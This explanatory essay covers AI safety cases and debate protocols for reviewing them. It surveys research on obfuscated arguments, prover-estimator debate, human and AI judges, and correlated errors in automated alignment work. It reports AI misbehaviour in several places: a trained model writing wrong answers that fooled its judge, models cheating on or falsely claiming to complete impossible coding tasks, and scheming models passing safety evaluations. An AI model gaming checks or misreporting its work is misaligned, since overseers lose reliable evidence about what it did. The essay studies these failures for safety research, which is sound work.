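A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for over fifty years, and they often run to several hundred pages, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which proposes using language models to review them. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they are a growing part of leading AI companies' safety policies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites studies in which language models drafted safety cases, including one for Baidu's self-driving software.

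Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests show that Gemini lacks at least one.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they found the weakest point in a premise rather than in the tests. The case assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no worked examples supporting this assumption and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company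 CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after an error in new code.

Only the first counterexample is severe by the reviewers' standard, which requires losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Still, both counterexamples put the premise in doubt, because they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. Both were accidents, so they don't show that someone could plan such harm unnoticed.

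The reviewers needed about four months of work in total, which would be hard to repeat for every new model. AI can suggest objections much faster, but someone has to judge them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes earlier research in which two safety experts reviewed AI-generated objections to a safety case and seldom agreed on how good they were.

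### Debate as a directed spot check

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system look for the errors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The full argument may be an enormous tree of claims, but the debate follows only one path through it. Each system tries to win, so it should steer towards its opponent's weakest claim.

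Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. In fact there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. At each stage Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
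| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks four additions, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. If a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must be false too, so Alice can't avoid losing if Bob knows the true counts. Thirty stages are enough for the numbers up to a billion. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to lead the judge to.

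Debate is related to the interactive proof, but the author's rival, Bob, chooses the questions, not the reader. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to short computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Unlike a PCP, debate leaves an error where it is and relies on Bob to find it.

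The judge learns little from a debate with a poor critic. If Alice's claim about the primes up to a billion contains one error and Bob picks the false half 90% of the time, he reaches the error in only 4% of debates, because he has to pick correctly each time, 30 times in a row.

When the argument is in ordinary language, the judge must also recognise the error once Bob has pointed to it. Irving and colleagues say the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they call an empirical question.

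### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, researchers who had tested debate with people in both roles found that a dishonest debater could win by making a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose n is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that n is prime. Bob can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that n is composite, but not to find its factors. Alice says that n has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and n. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob would have to locate a factor to know which. He can only guess, and Alice then divides the range he picked in the same way.

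Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that Bob's silence therefore means little. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves. For every question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one. The debater kept adding plausible subclaims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's wrong answer were correct and otherwise had about a 50% chance of being true. With enough subclaims, some were false, but even the debater didn't know which.

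Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. One already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and there were many places where a single mistake could have ruined it. Whether an argument is honest or dishonest, a judge who checks one of its claims will almost always find it correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support a large argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small enough to search or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

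*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in its experiments, where debaters could quote evidence from a text. But it suggests watching for them on harder questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim, and at the last stage a person judges the answer. If Alice named the direction correctly, she gains points in proportion to how far off Bob's estimate was. Otherwise, she loses points.

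Suppose Alice's claim needs ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 points. Her average gain is zero, so she gains nothing by obfuscating.

But if all ten subclaims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same figures, an honest Alice earns only 0.1 points for exposing him, although he has rejected a true claim. With more layers of subclaims, he can divide his error into even smaller parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that honesty wins therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. When all ten subclaims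 must hold, ρ is 10. When a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion.

Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, since one false step can invalidate them. A safety case often contains both mathematical subclaims and conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for the subclaims and reserve debate for the conclusions.

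The guarantee also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim of an honest argument, that the person at the end judges correctly, and that training leads to a state in which Alice's strategy is the best available to her when Bob can adapt to it. Even then, the protocol rewards honesty only on average over many questions. Bob's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error that came from the definition of stability, and three of the authors found and fixed it.

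*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers correctly support her conclusion. If a majority don't, at least 17 of the 66 must fail, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one that fails by checking a single paper at random. If she says 50 of 99, one bad paper would be enough to overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

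With five layers of such arguments, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 3,100 debates would catch it with 95% probability, while the whole tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. The protocol works for each question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judges only as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how they reach them. For arguments of this kind, debate amounts to a random spot check, and a manageable number of checks is enough because the rules exclude fragile arguments.

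### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 non-experts, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong.

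| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gains for people and for GPT-5.2 are statistically significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 is not. Debate clearly helped people, but their 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Accuracy that low would be a poor basis for releasing a dangerous system. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

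Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied how rhetorical tricks affect people's verdicts in debates between AI systems. Each of 369 people read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The figure may be somewhat high for such tricks in general, because the researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

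AI judges matter because companies can't afford to have people judge every answer during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken and treated its objections as testimony. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

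The best evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

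This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, since the judge favoured length. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, which they wouldn't have for a safety case.

### AI systems as expert witnesses

A debate can convey only reasons that someone can set out in steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly confident because of long experience, which they can't turn into an argument a layperson could check. The same may be true of AI models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that when AI seems to solve problems too hard for any efficient general method, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in practice. Anyone who relies on such an answer without an argument for it has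 to trust the AI.

In some ways an AI system makes a better witness than a human expert. People can score it on thousands of questions with known answers. If it gets 3,000 randomly chosen ones right, an error rate above one in 1,000 on questions of that kind is implausible. Few human experts have a record that can be tested so thoroughly. A second copy of the system can also act as its critic, with the same information and ability. And researchers can save a copy of the system as it was when it made a statement, then question that copy later without telling it how the debate has gone. Barnes and Christiano used this idea to stop debaters from changing what they meant.

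The record covers the wrong questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can safely test a powerful AI system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its results cover only problems with public benchmarks or automated audits, and may not extend to open-ended research.

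A model's good record on solvable tasks can also mislead, because it may not show how the model behaves when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible task 29% of the time.

Training makes the problem worse, because when people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that survive are the ones they tend to miss. This happens even if the model has no intent to deceive. The model may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

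An AI's word can therefore count as expert testimony on questions like those it has answered correctly before, in conditions like those of the test. These include many questions in programming and mathematics, but not whether a new model is safe. If an AI says that a new model is safe, a reader should treat its statement as a list of claims to check, as the successful judges did with what their critics said.

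### Ten papers with one mistake

A second AI witness adds little if it would make the same mistake as the first. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues put three copies of one model on a panel and let them discuss a debate. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time but a wrong answer only 18%. In panels of different models, the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one.

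Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute apply this to a plan that many AI developers favour, in which each generation of AI does the research to show that the next one is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety cases even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. In their example, an AI researcher writes ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same false assumption about how models behave, they can all be wrong.

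Suppose a scheming model would get a reassuring result from each of ten papers half the time, while a harmless model always would. If the papers are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in 1,000 times, so ten reassuring results should lower a 10% suspicion of scheming to about 0.01%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass them all, the suspicion should fall only to about 0.6%, roughly fifty times higher than if they were independent. Further papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it, just as adding referees who share a blind spot does little to reduce doubt about a proof.

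Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated, because the systems share training data and often the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. AI systems also produce far more papers, so there are more hidden connections to miss. Physicists could be wrong about the ether for decades without serious harm, whereas a company may discover its mistake about a dangerous model only after releasing it.

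Debate doesn't yet solve this. Most debate protocols assume that once people have judged the parts of an argument, they can easily combine them. In a safety case, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, and someone has to estimate how. Asking an AI system to pick out the few most important papers would make the probabilities easier to combine, but the reader would then have to trust its choice.

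Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The share of errors the second team misses would help a reader estimate the chance that a reviewed argument is still flawed, one of the inputs to Ord and colleagues' formula. The estimate would probably be too low, because the first team can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.
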